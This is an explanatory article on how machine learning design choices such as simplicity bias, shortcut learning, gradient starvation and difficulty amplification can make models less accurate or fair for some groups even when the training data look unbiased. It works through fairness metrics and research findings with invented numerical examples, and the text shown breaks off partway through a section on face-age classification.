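# How machine learning algorithms can produce unfair outcomes from apparently unbiased data

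## What would it mean for the algorithm, and not the data, to cause bias?

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference between groups of people in how a computer system treats them, or in how well it works for them. It became a public concern in the 2010s, as lenders, employers, hospitals and courts adopted machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from records of past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. The usual explanation is that the records are biased. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical study of the dispute, quotes the best-known version of this explanation. In June 2020, after a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned Barack Obama into a white man, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, commented: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." The tool had learned mainly from pictures of white people. LeCun added that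 if the same system were trained on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African.

But engineers make many choices between collecting the records and releasing a model, and researchers disagree about whether those choices can produce unfair outcomes from data that look fair. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "unbiased" and "cause".

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows an imaginary lending system through its stages. The lender gathers records of past borrowers. Each record holds features, the properties a model can use to predict (income, occupation, debt history), and a label, the recorded value the model has to predict (whether the borrower repaid). Out of 1,000 records,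 the lender might use 600 to train the model, 100 to choose between versions of it, and 300 for a final test.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is. A loss function gives each prediction a number, low when the prediction is close to the label and high when it is far off, and the training program averages these numbers over all *n* examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

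Here x₁ is the first person's features, y₁ is that person's label, f is the model and θ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Gradient descent then lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step, the program computes how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it most steeply: new θ = θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step. It repeats this thousands of times or more.

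The formula averages the loss without distinguishing between groups. Suppose the loss is the share of mistakes, and 80% of borrowers belong to one group. A model that errs on 1% of the majority and 21% of the minority has an average error of 5%, so by this measure it is as good as a model that errs on 5% of each group.

More than one model can also fit the same data. Suppose every past borrower with a steady job also had an old bank account, and no one else had either. A model could rely on the job, the account or a mixture of the two and have the same loss on these records. The predictions would differ only for applicants who have one without the other, such as a recent immigrant with a steady job and a new account. The result for that applicant depends on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. That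 tendency comes from the model's architecture, the starting values of its parameters, the step size, the moment when training stops and other decisions that look purely technical.

### Four meanings of "unbiased data"

People may call a dataset unbiased because it represents the groups equally, shows no association between group and label, has accurate labels, or leaves out the protected attribute (a trait, such as race, sex or age, that law or ethics limits as a basis for treating people differently). A dataset can have some of these properties without the others, as do the following invented hiring records, which use recruiters' ratings as the label.

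| Invented hiring records | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Rated "suitable" by recruiters (the label) | 50 | 50 |
| Able to do the job well (not recorded) | 50 | 70 |
| Career break on the CV (a feature) | 5 | 60 |
| Group membership among the features | no | no |

The groups are equal in size and the label is equally common in both, so the data pass two of the checks. They fail on accuracy, because recruiters rated 20 able members of group B unsuitable. Making the labels more accurate can also make the data less balanced. If those 20 labels were corrected, 70% of group B and 50% of group A would count as suitable, so group and label would no longer be unrelated.

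Leaving out group membership does not help much here either. Guessing "group B" for every applicant with a career break and "group A" for everyone else would be correct for 155 of the 200 applicants. The career break is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that omitting the attribute is called blindness and that researchers seldom favour it.

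The remedy depends on the kind of defect. Suresh and Guttag describe a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women because its training data included too few of these cases. Adding more records of women fixes the problem. A colleague finds that a hiring model rates women as less suitable and also adds records of women, but the model doesn't improve because the new records carry ratings from the same human assessors. The colleague's problem is label bias, which *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines as using a label that stands in for something hard to measure, and does so differently for different groups. It is called label choice bias when the designers could have chosen another quantity to predict. Even accurate labels can still lead to harm if they record an unjust past, which Suresh and Guttag call historical bias.

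### Gaps in selection, in errors and in accuracy

A claim that a model disadvantages a group also needs a measure of that disadvantage. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses three that are common in the field.

The gap in selection rate is the difference between the shares of each group that receive the favourable prediction, whatever their labels. A model with no such gap satisfies statistical parity. The gap in error rate is the difference between groups in how often the model misclassifies people with the same label. The false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the model rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it accepts. If both rates match across groups, the model satisfies equalized odds. The gap in accuracy is the difference between the groups' shares of correct predictions, which does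 not distinguish between the two kinds of mistake.

Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes in each group of the hiring table. In group A it accepts all 50 applicants rated suitable and 20 rated unsuitable. In group B it accepts 30 of those rated suitable and nobody else. Accuracy is 80% in both groups, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would see nothing wrong. Yet the model selects 70% of group A and 30% of group B, and its false negative rate is 0% in group A and 40% in group B.

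All three measures also assume that the recruiters' ratings are correct. A model that reproduced those ratings exactly would show no gap on any of the measures, yet it would still turn away the 20 able applicants whom the recruiters misjudged. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and regards such measures as diagnostics at best. He argues that even if a tool for predicting reoffending had shown no racial disparity, one could still ask whether the state should detain people for crimes they have not committed. The absence of a gap therefore does not show that a system is fair, but a gap is still a reason to investigate, and the measures remain useful for tracing where a difference comes from.

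### The case against blaming only the data

The best-known argument against LeCun's view is *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, an essay by Sara Hooker (2021), then a researcher at Google Brain. Hooker starts by pointing out that engineers can rebalance a dataset only if they know in advance which features cause the problem and have complete labels for the protected attributes and every proxy. They can rarely meet either condition with large collections of images, text or video, so some skew remains, and the harm it does depends on what the engineers do next.

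Hooker argues that no modeling choice is neutral, because the architecture, loss function and optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) all "express a preference for final model behavior". It is widely accepted that these choices affect accuracy. An overly flexible curve, for example, fits its training points but misses new ones. The same choices also determine which people the errors affect, even if no one has considered it. A standard loss function rewards only accuracy, and Hooker compares a model to a house built from a fixed supply of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. The essay cites work from 2019 and 2020 in which compressing a model, or protecting the privacy of its training records, reduced accuracy most for groups that were rare in the data. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because networks learn rare and difficult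 features late.

The essay gives good grounds for thinking that design can worsen a defect in the data, which is a narrower conclusion than it is sometimes cited for. In the compression and privacy experiments, the groups that lost most already had few examples in the data, and Hooker concedes that data and design together produce the overall harm. This evidence leaves open whether design can harm a group that is as large as the others and has the same share of favourable labels.

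Defenders of the data explanation have a strong reply. A training program receives only features and labels, so it can use only the regularities in them. If a model performs worse for one group, that group's records must have differed somehow, whether or not anyone noticed. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) formalize this reply in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* They show that if two groups have the same distribution of features, and neither the outcome nor the prediction depends on group membership once the features are known, then the expected error is the same for both groups, apart from chance differences in which examples end up in the training set. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) proves a lemma that a model that makes no mistakes has exactly the same discrimination as its training data. Some experiments also support the reply.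 Bell and Sagun (2022) report in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* that Hall and colleagues found that models did not exaggerate a correlation between group and label when the data contained none.

Even if all of this is true, the algorithm can still contribute to bias. The mathematical result requires groups to be alike in every feature that matters to the prediction. That condition is far stricter than any of the four everyday meanings of unbiased data, and real populations hardly ever meet it. Models also make mistakes, and under the same 2018 lemma, an imperfect model may discriminate even if it was trained on non-discriminatory data. When groups differ, the procedure determines how the difference affects outcomes. Stinson gives an example that does not involve machine learning. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in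 alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names contained no errors, so correcting the data would not have prevented the disparity.

So the reply shows that a consistent gap requires some difference in the data, but not that such a difference is enough to produce one. Stinson also separates where a bias arises from who is responsible for it, so finding that a gap arises during model building does not establish that the builders were careless. The tests below concern where a bias arises.

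### Three tests for locating the cause

If changing the algorithm while keeping the data fixed changes the gap in outcomes between groups, the algorithm contributes to that gap. Stinson describes a clear example from 2021 work by Ghadiri and colleagues. The k-means method sorts points into *k* clusters by placing *k* centres so that the total distance from points to their nearest centre is as small as possible. When it divides a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off into two clusters, it puts both centres inside the large group, because shortening many moderate distances reduces the total more than shortening a few long ones. With a modified objective and the same points, each group gets its own centre.

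A single comparison of trained models is not enough. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that measures of group fairness vary widely from one training run to the next, so a tester has to train each version many times before attributing a change in the gap to the algorithm. The comparison also has no neutral baseline. If one model has a gap of 3 points and another a gap of 8, the comparison can't show whether the first reduced a bias or the second added one. A gap can also shrink because a model has become equally bad for every group.

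**Compare the model with the Bayes-optimal predictor.** This supplies the missing baseline. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible expected error for a given data distribution. When all mistakes cost the same, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, it predicts a positive outcome whenever people with those features have more than an even chance of one. Chen and colleagues use it to split each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the optimal predictor makes. Bias, here a purely statistical term, is the error that remains because the model's typical prediction departs from the optimal one, and variance comes from the model's sensitivity to the particular sample it saw. The gap between groups 0 and 1 then splits in the same way:

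gap = | (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

In a hypothetical example, a model has an error of 20% for group 0, made up of 10 points of noise, 7 of bias and 3 of variance. Its error for group 1 is 12%, made up of 8 points of noise, 1 of bias and 3 of variance. Noise accounts for 2 points of the 8-point gap, and no change of algorithm can close that part without adding bias or variance somewhere. The other 6 points come from bias, because this type of model suits group 1 better, as a straight line might fit one group's pattern and miss the other's curve.

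Wang and colleagues apply a related idea to fairness constraints. They call discrimination inherent in the data distribution "aleatoric" and discrimination caused by model development "epistemic", and they estimate the best accuracy any classifier could reach under given limits on the three gaps. In 2023 they found that, given enough data, the leading methods for making models fairer already came close to that best accuracy on standard tabular datasets. The best achievable accuracy was lower when groups had different patterns of missing values.

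In practice, nobody has the optimal predictor for a real population. Chen and colleagues note that noise and bias are hard to estimate when there are many features, though the noise cancels when one compares two models on the same data. The baseline also depends on which features somebody chose to record, since measuring more of them can reduce the noise. Variance can come from the data and the algorithm together, as when a very flexible model is trained on a small sample. The predictor is also optimal only for the labels as recorded, so with the hiring table it would learn the recruiters' mistakes.

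Bell and Sagun compare the accuracy gap between groups when each group has its own model with the gap when one model is trained on everybody. In an invented example, the separate models reach 90% and 86% accuracy, and the joint model reaches 91% and 82%, so the gap grows from 4 points to 9. The first 4 points reflect how much harder the second group is for this kind of model, which depends on both the data and the model. The other 5 appear only when the groups share a model, an effect Bell and Sagun call difficulty amplification. They equalize group sizes and, where they can, the mix of labels, so that neither a shortage of data from one group nor an association between group and label can explain the result.

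A larger joint gap does not always mean the training procedure is at fault, however, because the same features can mean different things in different groups. Suresh and Guttag cite a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which phrases that might signal aggression elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. A separate model for this group could learn the local meaning, but a joint model given only the words must apply one reading to everyone, as must the Bayes-optimal predictor for those inputs. The joint model may therefore look faultless compared with that predictor, even though it does worse for the young people in Chicago than a separate model would. The cause in such a case is the decision to use one model for everyone without the context needed to distinguish the meanings.

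## Why do models learn some features and neglect others that predict as well?

When every past borrower with a steady job also had an old bank account, either feature would have worked equally well in the lender's model on those records. In such cases, neural networks, which are models made of layers of simple connected units, tend to learn simple functions and use easily extracted features. This inductive bias is known as simplicity bias. It often helps, since a simple rule is less likely to fit accidents in the training records. But it can also make a model depend on a feature that stops predicting well outside the training data, even when the model could have learned a more reliable one.

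### Digits joined to cars and trucks

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made 50,000 training images by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Every image in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every image in the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

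To find out which half the networks used, the researchers replaced the digit in each test image with one from another image picked at random, so that the digit no longer predicted the label. Accuracy fell to chance. When they shuffled the photographs instead, accuracy did not change. Four standard image architectures gave the same results. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeats the test and reports similar results, with 48.05% accuracy when the digits were shuffled and 99.85% when the photographs were.

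It is hard to measure how much simpler a digit is than a truck, so Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which they could measure a feature's simplicity by counting the thresholds needed to separate the classes. Some features needed a single threshold, with one class above it and the other below. Others arranged the classes in alternating bands along a line, so a model needed six thresholds to separate seven bands. In one dataset, the one-threshold feature predicted the label 95% of the time, and every banded feature predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the one-threshold feature and scored about 95% on new data. Without that feature, networks of the same size learned the bands from the same number of examples and scored 100%.

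So the neglected feature can be the better one. Because a perfect rule existed in these data, the missing 5 points came from the learning method. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not recover them.

### Unused, or never learned?

A network can ignore a feature in its predictions and still carry information about it in its inner layers. If this happened with the photographs, engineers might be able to repair the network by retraining only its last layer, which takes far less computation than retraining the whole network. Two works from 2026 address whether it did, but neither settles the question.

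*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) used similar images, but the photographs defined the label and the digits were only correlated with it. Chew and Wang swapped each half in turn and measured how much the output changed. The photographs accounted for 69.9% of the total effect, compared with 95.6% in a network for which the digits carried no information. The network had learned both halves, and its internal features mixed them. This is consistent with the 2020 result, because the digits in the original images predicted the label perfectly. When digits predict the label imperfectly, they leave errors that a network can reduce by learning the photographs.

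Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the original design with a small four-layer network. After ordinary training, its predictions followed the digits alone. Yunis then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's inner activity as its input, to tell cars from trucks. On models from the early rounds of the experiment, the probe was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yunis cautions that this figure is probably too high, because the probe was nearly as large as the network and could have done some of the learning itself. An untrained network also passes on some information about its input. These models may have learned a little from the photographs, but nothing close to a usable way of detecting cars.

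### Predictivity and availability

A feature may be easy to learn because it is simple, but size and repetition matter too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, from availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. A shortcut feature is highly available and predicts the label in training, but is not what the task is about. The core feature defines the task and still predicts the label when conditions change. The correlation between a shortcut and the label is called spurious because it holds in the training data but not in general.

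In their artificial data each example starts as two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A feature's predictivity, ρ, is the probability that its sign matches the label. The researchers fixed it at 0.9 for the core and varied it for the shortcut. They then spread the two numbers over an input of 100 values:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

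The w terms are random directions, and α is the amplification, which makes a feature larger or repeats it more often in the input. A feature can also be nested, meaning that it first passes through one or more random nonlinear layers. A model has to undo those layers to get the feature back, so nesting makes the feature less available.

A model that uses the shortcut is not necessarily at fault, because the Bayes-optimal predictor may use it too. The measure of shortcut bias allows for this:

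shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the Bayes-optimal predictor

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷᵢ sign(z_s,ᵢ)| − |Σ ŷᵢ sign(z_c,ᵢ)| )

Here n is the number of test points, which are spread evenly over all combinations of the two features, and ŷᵢ is the decision on point i, coded 0 or 1. Each sum measures how closely the decisions follow one of the features. If the two features are equally predictive, the optimal predictor gives them equal weight and has a reliance of 0, so a model that follows only the shortcut has a bias of +1.

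When two features were equally predictive, the trained networks relied more on whichever was more amplified. With enough amplification, they relied more on that feature even when it was less predictive. In one set of runs, the shortcut was 64 times as amplified as the core feature but matched the label only 85% of the time. This bias toward the shortcut grew as the researchers added layers. Linear models showed little of it, while it was larger in networks with nonlinear units such as the ReLU, which passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

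Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. With ReLU units, the more available feature has the greater influence whenever its α × μ is higher, where α is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, which rises with predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to a μ of 1.04. So the less predictive feature should have the greater influence once it is amplified about 1.24 times as much as the other. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, not its size. With linear units, the bias is exactly zero.

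In a more natural test, the researchers trained a standard image network to tell waterbirds from land birds. The bird itself indicated the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting fell much further than it would have for the optimal predictor. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy. The optimal predictor already gives the background its proper weight as evidence, so the extra drop in accuracy must come from how the network learns.

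These experiments, from before 2025, used image networks and small artificial tasks, but later work extends the finding to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies simplicity bias in transformers and cites another 2026 result showing that the bias can be strong enough for researchers to construct noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn from. It also cites 2025 work in which specially designed units made networks prefer complex functions instead. The bias is therefore strong in common designs, but engineers can in principle build networks without it.

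### Why a head start may or may not last

The effect of amplification is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose the model has two equally predictive, uncorrelated features, z₁ and z₂, and the data file stores the first in different units, as x₁ = a·z₁. The model's score is

w₁x₁ + w₂z₂ = (a·w₁)z₁ + w₂z₂

so the effective coefficient of the first feature is a·w₁. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its input. The first input is a times as large, so w₁ moves a times as far in one step, and a·w₁ moves a² times as far. If a is 4, the first feature gets a 16-fold head start. A step that raises the second coefficient by 0.01 raises the first by 0.16.

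*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives the general rule for very wide networks trained with squared error. The error linked to a feature shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the step size and λ grows with the feature's scale and with the share of the data that contains it. In the example, λ is 16 times as large for the first feature as for the second. By the time the model has removed 99% of the error linked to the first feature, it has removed only 25% of the error linked to the second.

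If training continues, though, the second feature catches up. The squared error of a linear model, plotted against its coefficients, forms a bowl with a single lowest point, and changing a feature's units does not change the model's predictions at that point. The head start therefore affects the model's predictions during training but not at the end, which is why linear models show so little shortcut bias.

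This correction requires records in which the two features disagree. If job and account always match, the bowl becomes a trough with a line of equally low points, and gradient descent stops at the first one it reaches. If the lender codes each feature as +1 or −1, scales the account by 4 and starts both weights at zero, gradient descent gives the account 16/17 of the total weight. An applicant with a steady job and a new account then scores 1/17 − 16/17, which is negative, and further training on those records would not change the decision.

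*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) fitted linear classifiers to images of digits whose texture always matched the label, using ten ways of representing the images, from raw pixels to the outputs of large pretrained networks. On average, the classifiers were right 98.7% of the time when texture and digit agreed and 0.5% when they conflicted.

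Lim and colleagues report that even after a linear network has converged, a shortcut that holds for most of the data keeps a large influence on the output, because relying on it gives the lowest average error. Hermann and colleagues' measure does not count this as bias, since the optimal linear predictor for those data does the same. Linear models rely on shortcuts little more than the optimal predictor does, but they can still make wrong predictions for the people for whom the shortcut is wrong.

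In a deep network, the correction may never happen. A feature's influence is the product of weights in successive layers, so each weight grows faster when the others are large, and a feature with a small early lead pulls further ahead. The error also has many low points instead of one. Shah and colleagues analyzed a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a one-threshold feature and a three-band feature. They proved that training ends with the weights on the banded feature still close to their random starting values.

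Besides the order of learning, the number of parameter settings that produce each solution may help explain which one a network learns. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes work by Chiang and colleagues, who compared these numbers for one of Shah and colleagues' examples. The simple solution took up about a million times as much of the parameter space as the complex one. If this holds widely, even a training method with no preference for fast-learned features would probably reach the simple solution.

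### How one feature starves another

Pezeshki and colleagues described a further obstacle in 2021 and named it gradient starvation. A network learns from its mistakes, so once it can avoid them by using one feature, it learns little about the others.

Classifiers commonly use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct and larger when the model is more confident. During training, each example changes the weights by an amount proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0, but once an easy feature has raised the margin to 5, it is about 0.007, some 75 times smaller. The same example may contain a second, equally useful feature, but the same factor scales the updates to that feature's weight, so the model then learns it much more slowly.

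Yunis illustrates this with networks that recognize cows by the grass behind them. When every cow stands on grass, learning the grass removes the error that would have made the network learn the cow. Only pictures of cows elsewhere still produce a large error, and if such pictures are rare, they add little to the average loss. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* summarizes the 2021 theorem as showing that the stronger one feature is, the weaker the network's response to the other. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in that theorem combines predictivity with availability, so the theorem cannot show which is responsible.

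*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) has a related theorem about the start of training. A model learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious feature is still stronger after its strength is reduced to account for the cases in which it misleads. The theorem does not cover how training ends.

### A proof for one small task

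*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the process from beginning to end for inputs of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to learn the combination. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label in most examples, and the remaining values are noise. Examples where the shortcut matches the label form the majority group, and the others form the minority group, which makes up a fraction λ of the data.

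The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains in the ordinary way, on small random batches with the logistic loss. Its learning goes through three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each hidden unit, the weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's outgoing weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
- **Phase Ib** brings exponential growth in the shortcut weights. The weights for the XOR rule grow at a similar rate but from a much smaller start, and by the end of the phase the network's answer is almost always just the third value.
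- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The network is now confident and correct on the majority group, so the shortcut grows more slowly. But the same confidence removes the push that the XOR weights need, and they hardly grow at all.

At the end of training, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, where C is a positive constant. As the number of inputs, d, grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. Minority accuracy falls below the 50% of random guessing because the shortcut gives the wrong label for every member of that group. Without the shortcut, the same kind of network learns XOR from roughly this number of examples, so a lack of data does not explain the low minority accuracy.

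The proof assumes an extreme correlation, with λ much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Most demographic groups are not that rare, and the examples in which a shortcut fails need not be either. LaBonte and Muthukumar need the assumption only for Phase II. Without it, they explain, a sizeable minority produces enough confident mistakes to push the shortcut weights back down, which lets some of the XOR learning resume. In their simulations with a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups correctly, though it used separate sets of units for the rule and the shortcut and never fully lost the shortcut.

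They also calculate that, in a simplified version with a single unit, the XOR weights recover at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ). This is about 0.40 when the minority makes up 10% of the data and 0.09 when it makes up 1%, so recovery is possible in both cases but more than four times slower in the second. Since the first two phases occur even with a sizeable minority, a model whose training stops early may keep a shortcut that longer training would have weakened.

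### When more data helps

If a shortcut survives because the evidence against it is thin, collecting more data looks like the obvious remedy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when it will work. They treat learning as the task of sending someone a list of labels in as few bits as possible, when the receiver already has the features. The sender can transmit a rule, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. The relevant cost of a rule is

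total cost = L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits per example caused by the rule's imperfect predictions. They estimate L from how quickly a network learns the rule, so a simple rule is one that a network can learn from few examples. Their hypothesis is that a trained network ends up with the rule that has the lowest total.

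The invented figures below compare three rules. One uses the shortcut, one uses the core feature, and one adds complicated clues about where each example came from. Those clues are highly predictive in the training data but useless elsewhere.

| Invented example (costs in bits) | L | D | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 100,000 | Total, N = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 500 | 0.35 | **850** | 35,500 | 3,500,500 |
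| Core feature | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5,050 | **10,000** | 505,000 |
| All clues | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | **50,000** |

With few examples, the shortcut has the shortest total description, counting the rule itself and the extra bits for each example. The core feature's total becomes shorter when N reaches the difference in rule length divided by the difference in extra bits per example, here 4,500/0.30 = 15,000. In this range, more data moves the network from the shortcut to the core feature. At 900,000 examples, the rule with all the clues has the shortest total and the network switches to it, so more data then makes the network perform worse in a new setting.

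If the shortcut predicts the training labels as well as the core feature does, the longer rule saves no bits in encoding the labels, so nothing offsets its extra length. This was true of the digits and photographs, where only examples in which the two features disagreed would have helped, however much similar data was added. The account may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time when a perfect one was present. The simple feature carried no information about 10% of the examples, and encoding a coin flip takes one bit, so the perfect feature saved only 0.1 bits per example. Offsetting each extra bit of complexity would take ten more examples. A dataset large enough for a network to learn the banded feature alone could then be too small for it to learn that feature when an easier one is present.

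Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which the networks had to sort into low and high numbers. Colour was the simple shortcut, and a set of watermarks was the complicated clue. They varied how reliable the colours and digits were and how many watermark patterns a network had to learn, then compared the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted networks would change features with the sizes at which they did. The correlation was an impressive 0.976, but the researchers knew every feature in advance and could separate them cleanly. Their networks also shifted gradually from one feature to another, where the theory predicts an abrupt switch. Features in real records overlap and interact, and nobody has a list of them, so the theory is more useful for explaining why more data did or did not help than for working out how many records a lender should collect.

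### From a neglected feature to an unfair result

Neglecting a feature does no harm as long as the feature the model uses keeps predicting correctly. A network that tells cars from trucks by the digit beside them makes no mistakes if each digit always appears with the same type of vehicle. The model becomes unfair to a group when the feature it uses fails more often for that group than for others, and the neglected feature would have predicted better for that group.

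Suppose the lender's past customers were all long-settled residents, among whom steady jobs and old accounts went together. The lender now receives applications from 1,000 people with steady jobs, all of whom would repay. Of these, 900 are long-settled residents, 2% of whom have no old account, and 100 are recent immigrants, 60% of whom have none. A model that learned to rely on old accounts rejects 18 residents and 60 immigrants. It is right about 92.2% of the applicants, but its false negative rate is 2% for residents and 60% for immigrants. A model that learned to rely on steady jobs rejects nobody, though it fits the old records no better than the first model.

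Which feature a model learns can depend on the feature's units, its size in an image or the number of thresholds it needs. These properties are unrelated to who bears the errors, so simplicity bias does not inherently work against disadvantaged groups. Sometimes the easier feature favours the group that would otherwise be worse off. But groups that are rare in the training data are at particular risk, because they supply few of the examples that would expose a bad shortcut and few of the errors that would lead a network to learn a better feature.

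The shortcut can also be a proxy for the protected attribute. Lim and colleagues note that most of the blond people in a widely used collection of celebrity photographs are women. A network trained on these photographs to recognize blond hair can lower its error by using signs of sex, and may then misclassify blond men. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in medical images, where a mistake can mean a missed diagnosis.

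Bell and Sagun argue that simplicity bias can harm a group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, if that group's examples are more complex for the model to learn than other groups' examples.

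## Why can a model serve one group worse when the data are balanced?

In 2023 Bell and Sagun tested their argument on datasets whose groups were equal in size and, where possible, had the same mix of labels. The models were still less accurate for some groups than for others, and training on all the groups together often widened the difference.

### Measuring the extra gap

Bell and Sagun call the accuracy gap between separately trained models the estimated disparity, d̃, and the gap in the joint model the observed disparity, d. The amplification factor is k = d/d̃, and difficulty amplification means k is above 1. If the separate models differ by 10 points, the joint model's gap is 11.9 points when k is 1.19 and 8.4 points when k is 0.84.

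Even the estimated disparity depends on the model. Bell and Sagun trained ten kinds of model to tell apart pairs of broad classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, was nearly perfect at separating flowers from aquatic mammals but much worse at separating insects from other invertebrates. The order of difficulty was partly similar for the other models, though the agreement was weak for some. The distance between the average images of two classes explained almost none of the variation in difficulty (R² = 0.058, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This distance is a crude measure, and a better one might predict more. Still, an auditor who inspects only the data can easily miss which group a particular model will classify less accurately.

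### Groups made from animals and flowers

To measure amplification under controlled conditions, Bell and Sagun combined an easy pair of classes with a hard one. In one task, flowers and aquatic mammals formed the easy group, while carnivores and medium-sized mammals formed the hard group. The network had to put flowers and carnivores in one category and aquatic and medium-sized mammals in the other.

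ResNet-18 learned the easy group's training images sooner, but eventually it classified every training image in both groups correctly. On new images, a gap between the groups remained, and it was larger than the gap between the separate models, mainly because the joint model did worse on the hard group. The experiment gave similar results with pictures of clothing. With handwritten letters, the gap fell below the estimate for part of training and ended only slightly above it.

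The researchers then sampled 30 such tasks and estimated k as the slope of the line relating observed to estimated gaps. It was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller network from the 1990s. Both effects are modest. If the margins are standard errors, as they are in the paper's plots, k is about 1.6 standard errors above 1 for ResNet-18 and four below 1 for LeNet, so the evidence that LeNet narrows gaps is stronger than the evidence that ResNet-18 widens them.

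This does not make LeNet the fairer choice. Bell and Sagun note that the simpler models had poor average accuracy and suggest that these models may have been too weak to learn even the easy group well.

Four design choices had different effects on ResNet-18:

- **Width.** Adding units to each layer brought k down almost to 1.
- **Stopping time.** The factor peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled a little above 1, so stopping early can leave a larger gap.
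- **Weight decay.** This common penalty on large weights made almost no difference.
- **Gradient penalty.** Penalizing the network according to how steeply its output changes with its input pushed k below 1.

Bell and Sagun attribute amplification to simplicity bias. This explanation fits the early peak, since networks tend to learn simple functions first, but it fits the effects of the penalties less well. The researchers expected weight decay to favour simpler functions and so increase k, but k did not increase. The gradient penalty adds λ(‖∇ₓf(x)‖ − C)² to the loss, where ∇ₓf(x) is the slope of the output with respect to the input. A low C favours simple functions and a high C favours complex ones, yet k fell below 1 at every value they tried. The low values should not have helped if a preference for simplicity were the whole cause.

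### Ages and household incomes

Real groups differ in more complicated ways than flowers and carnivores do. FairFace contains 97,698 photographs of faces, which crowdworkers labelled with perceived age, race and gender. Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 to sort the faces into nine age ranges. They made the seven race groups equal in size and gave each the same distribution of ages, so associating a race with an age could not help the model.

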